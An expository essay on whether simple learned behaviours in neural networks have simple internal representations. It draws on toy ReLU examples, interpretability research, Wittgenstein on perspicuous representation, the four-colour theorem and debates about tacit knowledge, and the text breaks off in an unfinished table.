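# Whether simple learned behaviours correspond to simple internal representations in neural networks

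## What does it mean to say that a behaviour, or a representation, is simple?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers using many adjustable values, called weights. Developers normally don't choose the weights themselves but use a training procedure, which makes many small corrections until the outputs are close to what the developers want. Large networks translate, recognise faces and write code, but researchers also study very small ones that only add two numbers or find the second-largest number in a list. One sentence can describe what such a small network does, but that doesn't settle whether its internal workings are equally simple. The answer depends largely on what "simple" means.

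Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a trained network's weights and internal values, what algorithm it runs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give its aim as evaluating, predicting and controlling what networks do. The practical reason is that tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try, so checking the mechanism could catch what testing misses. They also count scientific curiosity as a separate reason, because a network that plays chess or Go may have found a solution its developers never anticipated, and people could learn it from the network. They note that many studies assume that understanding a mechanism makes a system safer, and they call that assumption largely untested.

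### How a network computes

Suppose the task is to take two whole numbers, a and b, each between 0 and 99, and output the larger. A network does this with units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. This bend matters, because without it any stack of layers would collapse into a single weighted sum. Units sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. For an input x, two layers with a ReLU between them compute

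W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where W₁ and W₂ are grids of weights and b₁ and b₂ are biases. The same formula, as Barez and colleagues set out, describes one of the two main building blocks of the original transformer, the design behind today's language models.

Two units in the middle are enough for the larger-number task. The first computes h₁ = ReLU(a − b), the second computes h₂ = ReLU(b), and the output is h₁ + h₂. For 9 and 4, the units take the values 5 and 4, which add up to 9. For 4 and 9, they take the values 0 and 9, which also add up to 9. A unit's value for a given input is its activation, and the activations of a whole layer form a vector, which is (5, 4) for the first input and (0, 9) for the second.

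A person picked the weights here, but training starts from random ones. Gradient descent then measures the error on a set of examples (the loss), works out which direction to change each weight to reduce that error, moves each weight a small step that way, and repeats. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write a basic version as θ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = θ⁽ᵗ⁾ − η∇L(θ⁽ᵗ⁾), where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size. They see complexity rather than opacity as the obstacle to a theory, since anyone with the network can record every weight and activation.

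### Terms for what is inside

A network's behaviour is its mapping from inputs to outputs. Two networks can have the same behaviour but compute it in different ways. A representation is a pattern of activations that carries information about a feature and that later parts of the network may use. A feature is a property or variable, such as "this word is plural" or, in the example, "a exceeds b by 5".

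A feature has a linear representation if it lies along a direction in the space of activations, so that a weighted sum of activations gives its value. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the weak claim that networks store some features this way from the strong claim that they store all features this way. It finds good support for the weak claim and cites work that refutes the strong one for some models. A layer may also hold more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition and causes some interference between the features.

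A circuit is a set of units and connections that carries out an identifiable part of a computation. In the two-unit network, the path through h₁ is a circuit that computes how much larger a is.

Researchers have two main tools for testing such descriptions. One is the probe, a small model trained to predict a property from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes detect correlations, so the network may not use the information. The other tool is intervention, in which researchers change or remove an activation and see how the output changes. With h₁ fixed at zero, the two-unit network always outputs b, so 9 and 4 now give 4. This shows that the output depends on h₁ in the way the description predicts.

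### Four senses of "simple"

The first sense concerns the behaviour alone, which is simple if it has a short description. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares strings of 10,000 binary digits. One is "0001" repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program can print. Another comes from tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it is almost certain to be about as long as the string. The description length of an object is the number of bits in its shortest description in a fixed language. When that language is a general-purpose programming language, this length is the object's Kolmogorov complexity. The definition applies to a behaviour because one can list its outputs in order. The larger-number task, for example, becomes a list of 10,000 answers that a very short program can print.

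This definition has two difficulties. No program can find the shortest description of every object, so in practice people have to use more restricted languages or upper bounds. The length also depends on the choice of language. Switching from one general-purpose language to another changes it by at most a constant, which is harmless for long strings. But toy tasks involve small amounts of data, for which Grünwald warns that the result may depend on arbitrary details of syntax.

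Some tasks that take one English sentence to state may also have no short, complete description. "Tell the dogs from the cats" is brief because the listener already knows what dogs and cats look like. Simon and colleagues invite their readers to write down a function that does this from pixel values, and remark that people invented deep learning because doing so is difficult. It would not be surprising if a network that learned such a task had complicated internal representations.

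A second sense is having few parts, whether units, dimensions or connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, measure this by stripping a network down to the smallest circuit that still does a given task and counting the connections left. One of their circuits, which closes quoted text in Python code with the matching single or double quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. But they call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, and each of the three circuits they read by hand took roughly a day of a researcher's work, although they had picked ones that looked simple.

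Counting a network's parts requires choosing what counts as a part. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, observe that a unit-by-unit description of a network is perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long. They look instead for components that add up to the network's weights and are each as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any one input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish three measures of an explanation's simplicity: the number of entities it posits, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. They note that different measures may rank the same explanations differently.

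A representation is simple in the third sense, ease of readout, if a weighted sum of activations recovers the feature of interest, no matter how many units the sum includes.

A network's internals are simple in the last sense, or legible, if a person can find and follow an account of how the network does what it does. According to Sharkey and colleagues, someone who understands the mechanism can use that knowledge to predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Unlike the other three kinds of simplicity, legibility depends on who is trying to understand the network, what concepts they already have and how much time they have.

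### How the senses come apart

In the larger-number task, networks of very different sizes can produce the same behaviour. Each number can be fed in as a row of 100 switches with one switch on. A network can then work as a look-up table, with one middle unit for every possible pair of numbers. Each unit adds its two switches and subtracts 1, so it outputs 1 for its own pair and 0 for every other. Its outgoing weight is the answer for that pair. This network needs 10,000 middle units and about 30,000 connections, while the two-unit network needs about 300 connections for the same switches. Both networks give the same answer for every input, so their behaviour has the same description length.

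A person who spots the table's pattern can still understand all of it, because every unit has an exact meaning and a short loop would print all the weights. The table has many parts but a short description. Now suppose we multiply each middle unit's incoming weights and bias by a random positive number and divide its outgoing weight by the same number. No output changes, because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output equally, but an exact description of the weights now has to include 10,000 random numbers. Nobody needs those numbers to understand the computation, so even for the inside of a network, description length depends on whether one describes the weights or the algorithm they carry out.

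Because the table has a separate unit for every pair, a linear readout (a weighted sum of its activations) can produce any function of the two numbers, including whether a + b is prime. A probe for prime sums would therefore be perfectly accurate, even though the network does not use that property.

A rotation does different damage. Take the two-unit network and, after the ReLU, replace h₁ and h₂ by two mixtures:

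u = 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ and v = −0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂.

For the inputs 9 and 4, u is 6.4 and v is 0.2. Computing the output as 1.4u + 0.2v still gives 9, and it gives the correct answer for every other pair too. No information is lost, because 0.8u − 0.6v equals h₁ exactly. The layer still has two dimensions, and the features are as linearly readable as before. But neither u nor v alone is a quantity with a natural name.

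Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured this effect in a network that classifies scenes. For each unit, they marked the image regions where it was most active and compared them with regions that people had labelled "lamp", "grass", "red" and so on. If the overlap passed a threshold, the unit counted as a detector for that concept. When they applied a random rotation to a layer of 256 units, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. The layer kept the same discriminative power, because the next layer can undo the rotation.

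The result also shows that the original units were special, because rotation would not have made units less readable if every direction in the layer were equally meaningful. The likely reason is that the activation function acts on each unit separately, which distinguishes the units from other directions. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) supports this by repeating the test on networks without an activation function at that layer. Rotation did not make the units in those networks less readable, although far fewer of them were readable to begin with.

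### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that a network with a simple job must be simple inside may have any of three claims in mind.

One claim is that some simple network can do the task. The two-unit network proves this for the larger-number task. Sharkey and colleagues describe tools that compile simple programs into weights that carry them out exactly, so the claim also holds for many other short rules.

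The claim that training arrives at such a network is much bolder. The loss depends only on outputs, and the two-unit network, the look-up table and the rotated version give the same answer to all 10,000 pairs, so they have the same loss. Any preference among them has to come from elsewhere, such as the architecture, the random starting weights or the way gradient descent moves through the possibilities. Simon and colleagues report that training is widely believed to favour simple functions, but precise results exist only for highly specific settings. They leave open whether training minimises any general notion of complexity and, if it does, whether that would be Kolmogorov complexity, circuit size, the overall magnitude of the weights or something else. A preference for simple functions would in any case be a preference for simple behaviour, so it would not rule out the look-up table, which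 behaves just as simply.

Existing methods can miss simplicity that is there. A researcher who inspected the rotated network one unit at a time, for example, would report a muddle. The methods can also produce a tidy account that is wrong. Sharkey and colleagues list several "interpretability illusions", convincing interpretations that later turned out to be false, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a case in which two groups published apparently valid but contradictory explanations of the same model. A failed search is therefore weak evidence of complexity unless there is reason to think the method would have succeeded on a simple network. One way to check is to test the method on compiled networks, because someone wrote the program and so knows in advance what the method should find, which nobody does for a trained network.

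## What is a perspicuous representation?

Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951), a philosopher who wrote mainly about language, mind and mathematics, discussed an idea close to legibility. He held that people can have all the relevant facts and still not understand, because the facts are badly arranged. He called an arrangement that fixes this an *übersichtliche Darstellung*. Translators have used "perspicuous representation", "perspicuous presentation" and "surveyable representation", and the German adjective describes something that one can take in as a whole.

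### Seeing connections

The main text is §122 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He writes that people often fail to understand because "we do not command a clear view of the use of our words". Any English speaker can use the word "know", for example, but most get lost when asked what knowledge is. A perspicuous representation produces the understanding that consists in "seeing connexions", which is why he thinks it is important to find or invent intermediate cases. The passage doesn't define the term further or give an example.

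An earlier version of the passage, from 1931, in Wittgenstein's *Remarks on Frazer's The Golden Bough*, is more helpful. In *The Golden Bough*, the anthropologist James Frazer had collected rituals from around the world and explained them as early, mistaken attempts at science. Wittgenstein objects that a hypothesis about historical development is only one way of arranging such material. One can also group the rituals to show their resemblances, without claiming that any grew out of another.

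He illustrates this with an ellipse that gradually turns into a circle. The equation x²/a² + y²/b² = 1 describes an ellipse, which is a flattened oval when a = 2 and b = 1. Raising b to 1.3, 1.6 and then 1.9 makes it rounder, and at b = 2 it is a circle. The intermediate shapes make an existing connection between the oval and the circle easier to see, but they don't show that the oval used to be a circle.

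The method comes partly from Goethe's botany. Goethe treated leaves, petals and stamens as variations on a single form, and argued for this by comparing them and pointing to transitional forms. Wittgenstein applies a line from Goethe's poem on the subject, "And so the chorus points to a secret law", to Frazer's collection, and mentions the schema of a plant as one model for presenting such a law. His first English translators, Miles and Rhees, added a gloss that is not in the German. It describes a perspicuous representation as setting out a whole field so that one can pass easily from one part of it to another, which is about as close to a definition as anyone has come.

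### The colour octahedron

Wittgenstein gave a concrete example in *Philosophical Remarks*, a typescript from 1930. It is an octahedron with red, yellow, green and blue, in that order, at the corners of a square. White sits above the square and black below it, and both are joined to all four corners. The octahedron summarises what he called the grammar of colour words, meaning the rules for which descriptions make sense. For example, red is next to yellow because "reddish yellow" makes sense, and opposite green because "reddish green" does not. He stressed that the figure is about colour concepts, not pigments, light or the retina.

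A list of the six possible pairs of the four colours, with four mixtures allowed and two ruled out, would give the same information as the square. But anyone using the list would have to learn six separate facts, whereas on the square the two excluded pairs are the diagonals.

Wittgenstein also considered arranging all the shades in a straight line from black to white. One would then need extra rules to forbid certain transitions, and the line with its rules would have the same structure as the octahedron. A poor notation therefore keeps all the content but turns some of it into a list of exceptions. Even the octahedron can mislead a reader who takes its distances literally. The edge from red to blue has a midpoint, but Wittgenstein denied that any colour is exactly halfway between the two.

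### A map, or a new way of looking

Interpreters disagree about whether every perspicuous representation has to be an orderly summary of this kind. Martin (2016) compares the main readings in *Wittgenstein on Perspicuous Presentations and Grammatical Self-Knowledge*. For Peter Hacker, a perspicuous representation is a table that shows all the rules for using an expression and is easy to take in. Gordon Baker once defended this view with Hacker, but later held that anything counts if it brings out a neglected aspect of how we use a word. For instance, someone who thinks of the mind only by analogy with the brain may need to see what the word "mind" has in common with quite different words. Such a comparison doesn't have to be complete or even easy to survey, as long as it clears up the confusion. Hans Sluga takes a position in between, on which the representation is easy to grasp but, like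 any model, covers only part of its subject.

Hacker likes to compare the method to drawing a map from a high vantage point. Savickey (2014), in *Wittgenstein and Hacker*, points out that when Wittgenstein compared language to a country or a town, he talked about walking around in it until one knows the way. He also imagined a person who always finds the shortest route through a city but can only draw a completely wrong map of it. Hacker concedes that, on his reading, Wittgenstein rarely practised the method he called fundamental. But the *Investigations* does contain many small invented cases, such as a builder and an assistant whose entire language consists of the words "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". Savickey argues that these cases are already the clear view, not just preparation for it.

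Hacker's concession counts heavily against his reading, and so does §132 of the *Investigations*, where Wittgenstein says he wants an order for a particular purpose, "one out of many possible orders". But the octahedron is a table of rules, so the term probably covers both maps and well-chosen comparisons. The difference matters when applying the idea to neural networks. Hacker's standard would require an account of a network to set out everything the network does in a form that a person can survey, while Baker's would require only that it answer the question that puzzled somebody.

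Martin thinks grammar is hard to survey because of our own confusion. He rejects the assumption, shared by all three readings, that it is hard to survey because language is so complex. He relies on §125, where Wittgenstein describes people as entangled in rules they laid down themselves. If Martin is right, a thing can have few parts and still not be perspicuous. Similarly, Wittgenstein writes in §129 that the most important aspects of things are hidden from us "because of their simplicity and familiarity".

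### Taking in a proof

Wittgenstein made a related demand of mathematics. In *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, which editors assembled from his notes and published in 1956, he wrote that a mathematical proof must be surveyable. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, quote his explanation that we call a structure a proof only if it is easy to reproduce, and that we must be able to decide with certainty whether we have the same proof twice. *A mathematical proof must be surveyable* (2006) interprets surveyability as the ability to copy a proof reliably, as one copies a picture. This is a weaker requirement than "seeing connexions", since people can copy a proof without seeing why it works.

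Even this modest demand depends on notation. Here is a sum in strokes:

/ / / / / / / / / / / / + / / / / / / / / / / / / / / / = / / / / / / / / / / / / / / / / / / / / / / / / / / /

In decimals, the sum is 12 + 15 = 27. The two lines have the same content, but only the decimal version can be checked at a glance, by adding 2 to 5 and 1 to 1. A reader of the strokes has to count them, and probably wouldn't notice if one were missing. *Marks of Mathematical Concepts* credits the logician Hao Wang with observing that numbers above ten are already hard to handle in stroke notation.

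The gap widens quickly as numbers grow, because a whole number n takes n strokes but only ⌊log₁₀ n⌋ + 1 digits (the half-brackets mean rounding down). For 2,712 + 1,515 = 4,227, the decimal method takes four column additions and one carry, while the stroke version has 8,454 strokes. Arrangement and the reader's knowledge also matter. Grouping the 27 strokes as ///// ///// ///// ///// ///// // makes them much easier to count without changing their number. Decimals don't help someone who has never learned that the 2 in 27 stands for twenty.

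A short program can translate either notation into the other, so the two versions of the sum have almost the same description length in a general-purpose programming language. By that measure they are about equally simple, but one is clearly simpler for a human reader.

Logicists such as Bertrand Russell wanted to derive arithmetic from pure logic. According to *A mathematical proof must be surveyable*, Wittgenstein tried to undermine such systems by stressing that nobody can survey the proofs written in them. Floyd, in *Wittgenstein, Turing, and "Surveyability"*, denies that Wittgenstein meant to refute logicism and thinks he was drawing attention to what mathematicians do in practice. On either reading, rewriting a calculation in more basic symbols can make it harder to understand, even if it stays correct.

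### The four-colour theorem

The demand became practical in 1976, when Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem with unprecedented use of computers. Under the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a stretch of border have different colours. Francis Guthrie had guessed this in 1852 while colouring a map of the counties of England.

The outline of the proof is easy to follow. If some maps needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map, and it would have to contain at least one of a certain set of arrangements of countries. But each arrangement in the set is "reducible", which means that a smallest five-colour map can't contain it, so no such map exists. The hard part is finding a suitable set and checking all of it. Alfred Kempe's failed proof of 1879 had four cases, but Secco and Pereira put the number in the computer proof at more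 than a thousand, far too many to work through by hand. Appel recalled that people over forty in an early audience could not believe a proof by computer, while those under forty could not believe one that relied on 700 pages of hand calculation.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the theorem means changing what we mean by "proof". He said that proofs convince people, and that people can survey them and put them into formal logic. The new proof was convincing and could be formalised, but no mathematician had surveyed it or ever could. Mathematicians trusted the computer for the part it had done, and that trust rests on experience of how computers behave. He concluded that this was the first theorem known through something like an experiment and not by reasoning alone.

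Most of the replies that Secco and Pereira discuss reject at least part of this. Paul Teller thought that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. Teller counted a good mathematician's difficult proof as a proof in the ordinary sense even if he couldn't follow it himself, and he saw no reason to treat a computer's proof differently. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the proof rests partly on experience but denied that this was new, because people who calculate by hand also have to believe that they made no mistakes. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that we know the theorem only through experience, but added that a computer's report can deserve more trust than a person's. Stuart Shanker went further than Tymoczko and drew on Wittgenstein to deny that Appel and Haken had proved anything.

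Secco and Pereira point out that Tymoczko used "survey" loosely, sometimes for taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes for checking it line by line. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler. A proof is locally surveyable if a person can check each step, and globally surveyable if they can grasp why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. On Secco and Pereira's view, people can't check every step of the four-colour proof, but they can understand the rules that generate the cases and why those cases suffice.

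This reply seems the most useful because it separates trust from understanding. A proof-checking program has since verified the whole argument, which largely answers the worry about errors, but the thousand cases are no easier to take in. In *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, Thomas found it amazing that such a simply stated result had resisted proof for so long. He wrote in 1998, more than twenty years after the first proof, that the result was "not yet fully understood".

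### From words to weights

A small trained network often has the opposite problem. A patient person can check every multiplication and addition for one input by hand, but may have no idea why the steps lead to the right answer. The weights and architecture together determine every output, but a complete and correct list of the weights can still fail to give any understanding, just as the stroke version of a sum can.

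Using perspicuity as a standard for neural networks extends Wittgenstein's idea to a subject he never considered. He did discuss the brain, most famously in §608 of *Zettel*, where he doubts that thinking must have an orderly counterpart there, but his subject was words, which his readers already knew how to use. He says in §126 of the *Investigations* that philosophy neither explains nor deduces anything, because "everything lies open to view", and that what is hidden is of no interest to it. A network's weights also lie open to view, in that anyone with the file can print them, but nobody knows in advance what they compute. Finding out takes hypotheses and experiments, which he wanted to keep out of philosophy.

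Extending the idea to neural networks also removes a safeguard. English speakers can say whether a description of how they use the word "know" is right, but no one can check a description of a network's weights that way, so even a clear and satisfying account has to be tested by intervening on the network. Wittgenstein also did not offer a way to measure perspicuity, whereas some researchers have since tried to define full understanding of a network formally.

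His point about notation carries over well, and so does his use of intermediate cases. The rotation that made the two-unit network hard to read mixed its middle values, h₁ and h₂, at an angle of about 37 degrees. For a general angle θ, the mixtures are

u = cos θ · h₁ + sin θ · h₂ and v = −sin θ · h₁ + cos θ · h₂,

and the output is (cos θ + sin θ)u + (cos θ − sin θ)v, which always equals h₁ + h₂. As the angle shrinks, u gets closer to h₁ and v to h₂, and at zero they are the original values again. Somebody who follows the series can see that the muddled network and the readable one do the same thing, much as the row of ellipses connects the oval with the circle, and without supposing that training ever took the network along that path. They still need to know what a weighted sum and a ReLU are, or the readable version will mean as little to them as 27 does to a person who has never learned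 decimals.

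## Must an ability that is simple to describe have a simple counterpart inside?

Long before anyone took a trained network apart, philosophers argued about whether regular behaviour must come from something inside that is regular in the same way. The intuition is that a person who reliably adds numbers must have the rules of addition somewhere in the head, and that a network that reliably outputs the larger of two numbers must contain some version of "pick the larger". Several of the philosophers' arguments fit networks better than they fit brains.

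### Order out of chaos

In §608 of *Zettel*, Wittgenstein questions whether orderly behaviour must have an orderly counterpart in the brain. Klagge's *Wittgenstein on Non-Mediative Causality* traces the remark to a typescript dictated in late 1947. Wittgenstein grants that orderly impulses leave the brain when somebody talks or writes, but asks why the order should continue further in: "Why should this order not proceed, so to speak, out of chaos?" He compares this with a plant whose seeds always produce the same kind of plant, although nothing in the seed corresponds to it. Somebody could predict the plant only by knowing where the seed came from, not by examining it.

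Wittgenstein goes further in the remarks that follow. In §610 he asks why remembering a man's name must require anything to be stored in the nervous system. In §613 he asks why a natural law shouldn't connect the first and last states of a system without covering the states in between. An imagined critic objects in §614 that nobody would talk this way about a machine. Wittgenstein replies by asking who says that a living body is a machine in this sense, but he does not dispute the critic's claim about machines.

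Readers disagree about what Wittgenstein was suggesting, and McDonough's *Spengler, Wittgenstein and the Emergence of Language and Thought* lists the main proposals. Colin McGinn thinks he was suggesting that normal people's brains might turn out to be in physical chaos. Others think he was denying that brain events are fully caused, attacking the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler's theory of electric fields in the brain, or anticipating neural-network models.

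McDonough rejects all of these because Wittgenstein held that philosophers should not advance theories, least of all about the brain. McDonough takes the "centre" to be human life and its history. *A Gestalt-Model of Zettel 608* (2016) compares the way thought arises from people's activities to the way a picture emerges from a jumble of perceptions. His point about theories is fair, but Wittgenstein offers the remark as a supposition, and one can suppose something without having a theory of it. Wittgenstein has also just described impulses "going out from my brain", so it is more natural to place the centre further back along the same path.

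The reading that links Wittgenstein to neural networks is more useful here. In *Wittgenstein and Connectionism*, Mills (1993) finds many similarities between Wittgenstein's later view of how people master language and connectionism, which models thinking with networks of simple units. In *Models of memory*, Stern reads the remarks as aimed at the idea that information in the brain is structured like language and has a particular location. On this reading, "chaos" means only that the brain does not store sentences in separate places. A network might instead have overlapping patterns. In an example from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, a network's pattern for coffee in a cup overlaps with its patterns for coffee in a can and coffee on a tree, but the patterns need not share a common core.

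The comparison with seeds is botanically wrong, since biologists can identify a plant from the structure and DNA of its seed. Wittgenstein may only have wanted his readers to imagine a different kind of seed, but what people can imagine is poor evidence about real brains. Experiments suggest that the order in speech continues into the brain, at least for some distance. Moses and colleagues (2019) recorded activity at the surface of the brain while participants listened to questions and spoke answers from a short list, and a computer identified in real time which question they were hearing or which answer they were giving. But such a decoder is a probe trained on one person's brain and a fixed list of phrases, so its success doesn't show how the brain produces speech or whether the process is simple.

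An artificial network doesn't have the kind of gap Wittgenstein imagined, because every step from input to output is a calculation that anyone can record. Chaos inside a network could only mean that no description of the steps is shorter or clearer than the steps themselves.

### When the interaction is its own simplest description

The vision researcher David Marr described this possibility in *Artificial Intelligence: A Personal View* (1977). A problem has what he called a Type 1 theory if someone can say what has to be computed, and why, before choosing an algorithm. Fourier analysis, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies, is an example because its definition doesn't depend on the algorithm used to compute it. A problem has only a Type 2 theory when many processes solve it by acting at the same time and their interaction "is its own simplest description".

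Marr's example was the folding of a protein, a long chain of molecules that twists into a particular shape. At any moment, only a few of the possible interactions along the chain determine how it folds. A simplified theory has to leave some interactions out, so it will fail if most of them are crucial at some stage. Large trained networks now predict the shapes of many proteins well, but nobody has extracted a short theory from them.

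Marr also warned that failing to find a Type 1 theory does not show that none exists, and this applies to interpretability too. He worried that people who settled too early for a complicated program would obscure the key to the problem with small programming decisions.

Marr distinguishes between kinds of problem, but a network may not solve a problem in the way its theory suggests. Picking the larger of two numbers has a Type 1 theory, yet training could still produce a network that gets every answer right through hundreds of small effects that cancel and reinforce one another. The theory would then explain why the answers are correct, but not how the network arrives at them.

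### The program that wanted its queen out

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a well-known example of a simple description with no obvious internal counterpart. In *Brainstorms* (1978), he reports a programmer's complaint about a rival's chess program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because opponents could count on chasing the queen around the board, but Dennett says that nothing in the program means anything like "I should get my queen out early".

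Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asks how a program could come to play like this. He is interested in programs that never write down the goal of moving the queen. He sets aside as dull the case in which a general rule, such as "bring out the highest-rated piece", makes the program write down that goal during the game, so that anyone who looked at its memory at the right time would find it.

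One such program considers its pieces in order of value, starting with the least valuable, and only considers the queen if no other piece has an acceptable move. This order should delay queen moves. But if the programmer designed the scoring for the middle of the game, to reward aggression, the program will move its queen too early, because few opening moves are aggressive enough for the other pieces to have an acceptable one. The habit comes from the search order and the scoring together.

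In another chess program, the habit of bringing the queen out early depends on the opponent. The program uses weak tactics to fight for the centre of the board, and good players respond in a way that leaves the queen as the only defence for its knights. Cummins remarks that getting the queen out is really the opponent's goal. He compares the program to directions such as "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon". They lead to his house, but nobody could use them to work out its location without a map or the actual streets. Similarly, nobody could discover the early queen moves by studying the program without its opponents.

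Cummins then imagines a program with an actual instruction to bring out the queen early, and denies that even this program believes it should do so. A rubber band stretches when pulled without representing a rule about stretching, and the program carries out its instruction in the same way. To count as a belief, the rule would have to be available as a premise in reasoning and open to revision when evidence counts against it. The program does represent the positions of the pieces, because it stores them and uses them to choose moves.

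The same sentence describes the behaviour of all these programs, yet a search for a "queen out early" part would succeed only in the last one. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that every simple description of behaviour has a matching item inside. It doesn't show that the insides are complicated, though. Cummins explains each mechanism in a paragraph, and someone who understood it could predict more than they could from the programmer's slogan, such as what would happen if the scoring changed.

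### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Dennett generalized the distinction in *Styles of Mental Representation* (1982), and Spitzer explains its three parts in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (2016). An explicit representation is a physical item, such as a written word or an entry in memory, that a system can interpret and use. An implicit representation is anything that follows logically from explicit ones. A system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "all donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if it never draws the conclusion.

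A tacit representation is know-how built into a system. Dennett's example is a pocket calculator. It explicitly represents the question, the answer and some intermediate results, but it doesn't look up a rule of arithmetic to get from one to another. Engineers arranged the circuits so that the outputs would follow the rules. Spitzer contrasts this calculator with one that finds every answer in a stored table, whose entries would be explicit because the machine consults them.

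Some philosophers prefer not to call know-how a representation. Andy Clark discusses a female cricket that finds a male by his song. Her hearing tubes transmit the song of her own species especially well, and each burst turns her towards the source and sets her walking, so she needs no separate steps for recognising the song, locating it and planning a route. Clark sees nothing here worth calling an internal representation. Spitzer replies that the cricket's body carries information about how to find a mate and evolved to carry it, which is enough for a tacit representation. They agree about how the cricket works, so their dispute is mostly about the word "representation". In a network, this sort of know-how lies in the weights, whereas the representations that interpretability researchers usually look for are patterns of activations.

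In the two-unit network for the larger-number task, the first unit explicitly represents how far the first number exceeds the second. No activation represents the rule "output the larger number", but the weights make the network follow it. The rule is therefore tacit, and the mechanism that implements it is very simple. The look-up table stores its answers explicitly but is enormous. So whether knowledge is tacit does not determine how complicated it is.

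Dennett also argues that some knowledge has to be tacit. Suppose a chess player moves a knight by consulting a mental note that it goes two squares in one direction and then one to the side. The player still has to apply the note to the board. If that takes a second note, applying the second will take a third, and so on without end. A mental picture of the board doesn't help, because the player still has to work out how the knight moves on the picture. So some parts of the player must respond correctly without consulting anything. Gilbert Ryle had used a similar regress in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against the view that intelligent action always starts with thinking about rules.

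Jerry Fodor, the leading defender of explicit mental symbols, answered by pointing to computers. A computer's program is explicit, but its most basic instructions need no further rules because the wiring carries them out. The regress stops quickly, and everything above the wiring can still be explicit. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the regress rules out stored rules altogether, but in making it Fodor concedes that the bottom level is tacit. The remaining dispute is over how much of an ability sits at that level. In an ordinary computer it is a small set of basic operations, while in a trained network it could be nearly everything the network has learned.

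### Sixteen sentences in one set of weights

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon built a network to illustrate the second possibility. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), they trained it to judge sixteen sentences, including "dogs have fur" (true) and "fish have legs" (false). Sixteen input units received a coded sentence, four middle units processed it, and one output unit gave a value near 1 for true and near 0 for false. They then trained another network on the same sentences plus "fish have eggs".

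They were arguing against the everyday idea that beliefs are separate things, any one of which can cause an action by itself. Suppose Alice believes that she can send email from her office and that she can meet her assistant there. She wants to do both, but it makes sense to say that she went today only because of the email. In the network, the same 68 connections store all the sentences, and most of them contribute to every answer. Ramsey and his co-authors conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information about dogs and fur, rather than some other sentence, caused a particular answer. The two networks also give the same answer about dogs, but their weights share no obvious feature that would explain this. If human memory works like this, they argue, there are no beliefs of the ordinary kind.

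Smolensky replied that networks with the same belief do have something in common, because their weights all lie in one region of the space of possible weights. A simpler network with no middle units makes his point easier to see. Suppose it codes "dogs have fur" as (1, 1, 0) and answers "true" when the weighted sum is above zero. The weights (3, −1, 2) give 3 − 1 = 2, and the weights (−2, 5, −4) give −2 + 5 = 3. None of the weights match, but both sets satisfy the condition

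w₁ + w₂ > 0.

This is a real property of the weights and can be described briefly, but it only restates that the network answers "true" to the sentence. It doesn't identify a part that stores this sentence and not others, and the boundary of the region is less simple when the network has hidden units.

Clark suggested looking at the activations instead. If similar inputs produce similar patterns in the middle units, researchers can sort the patterns into groups and treat each group as a distinct internal state. This reply is more promising because researchers can test it by changing a pattern and seeing whether the answer changes as predicted. But a belief is supposed to last. Alice still believes things about her office while she is asleep, whereas an activation pattern disappears when the network moves on to another sentence.

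The experiment shows that a network can store facts without a separate part for each. This network had only four middle units for sixteen sentences, so sharing was almost unavoidable, and a larger network might not share units in this way. It is also hard to tell whether the information in a set of weights is inseparable or whether nobody has found the right way to divide it. The rotated two-unit network also looked mixed up to anyone who didn't know which weighted sums to take.

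### Reasons to expect structure

The language-of-thought hypothesis is the main rival to this picture. As Spitzer explains, its defenders hold that thinking consists of operations on symbols in the brain that combine according to a grammar, much as words do. On this view, a person can infer "Socrates is short" from "Socrates is short and Socrates is ugly" because the longer thought contains the shorter one as a part.

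Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn gave the best argument for expecting a simple counterpart inside in 1988. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". We would expect this if the two thoughts are built from the same parts in a different order. A system that stored each thought as an unrelated pattern could easily have one without the other. This regularity in behaviour therefore seems to be evidence of a matching structure inside, and the evidence gets stronger as the number of combinations grows.

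Smolensky responded by showing how a vector can have such structure even though no unit stands for a word. Suppose the role of lover is (0.8, 0.6), the role of loved one is (−0.6, 0.8), John is (1, 0) and Mary is (0, 1). To put a person in a role, multiply each number for the role by each number for the person, which gives a grid of four numbers, and then add the grids for the two roles. The results are:

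| Thought | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
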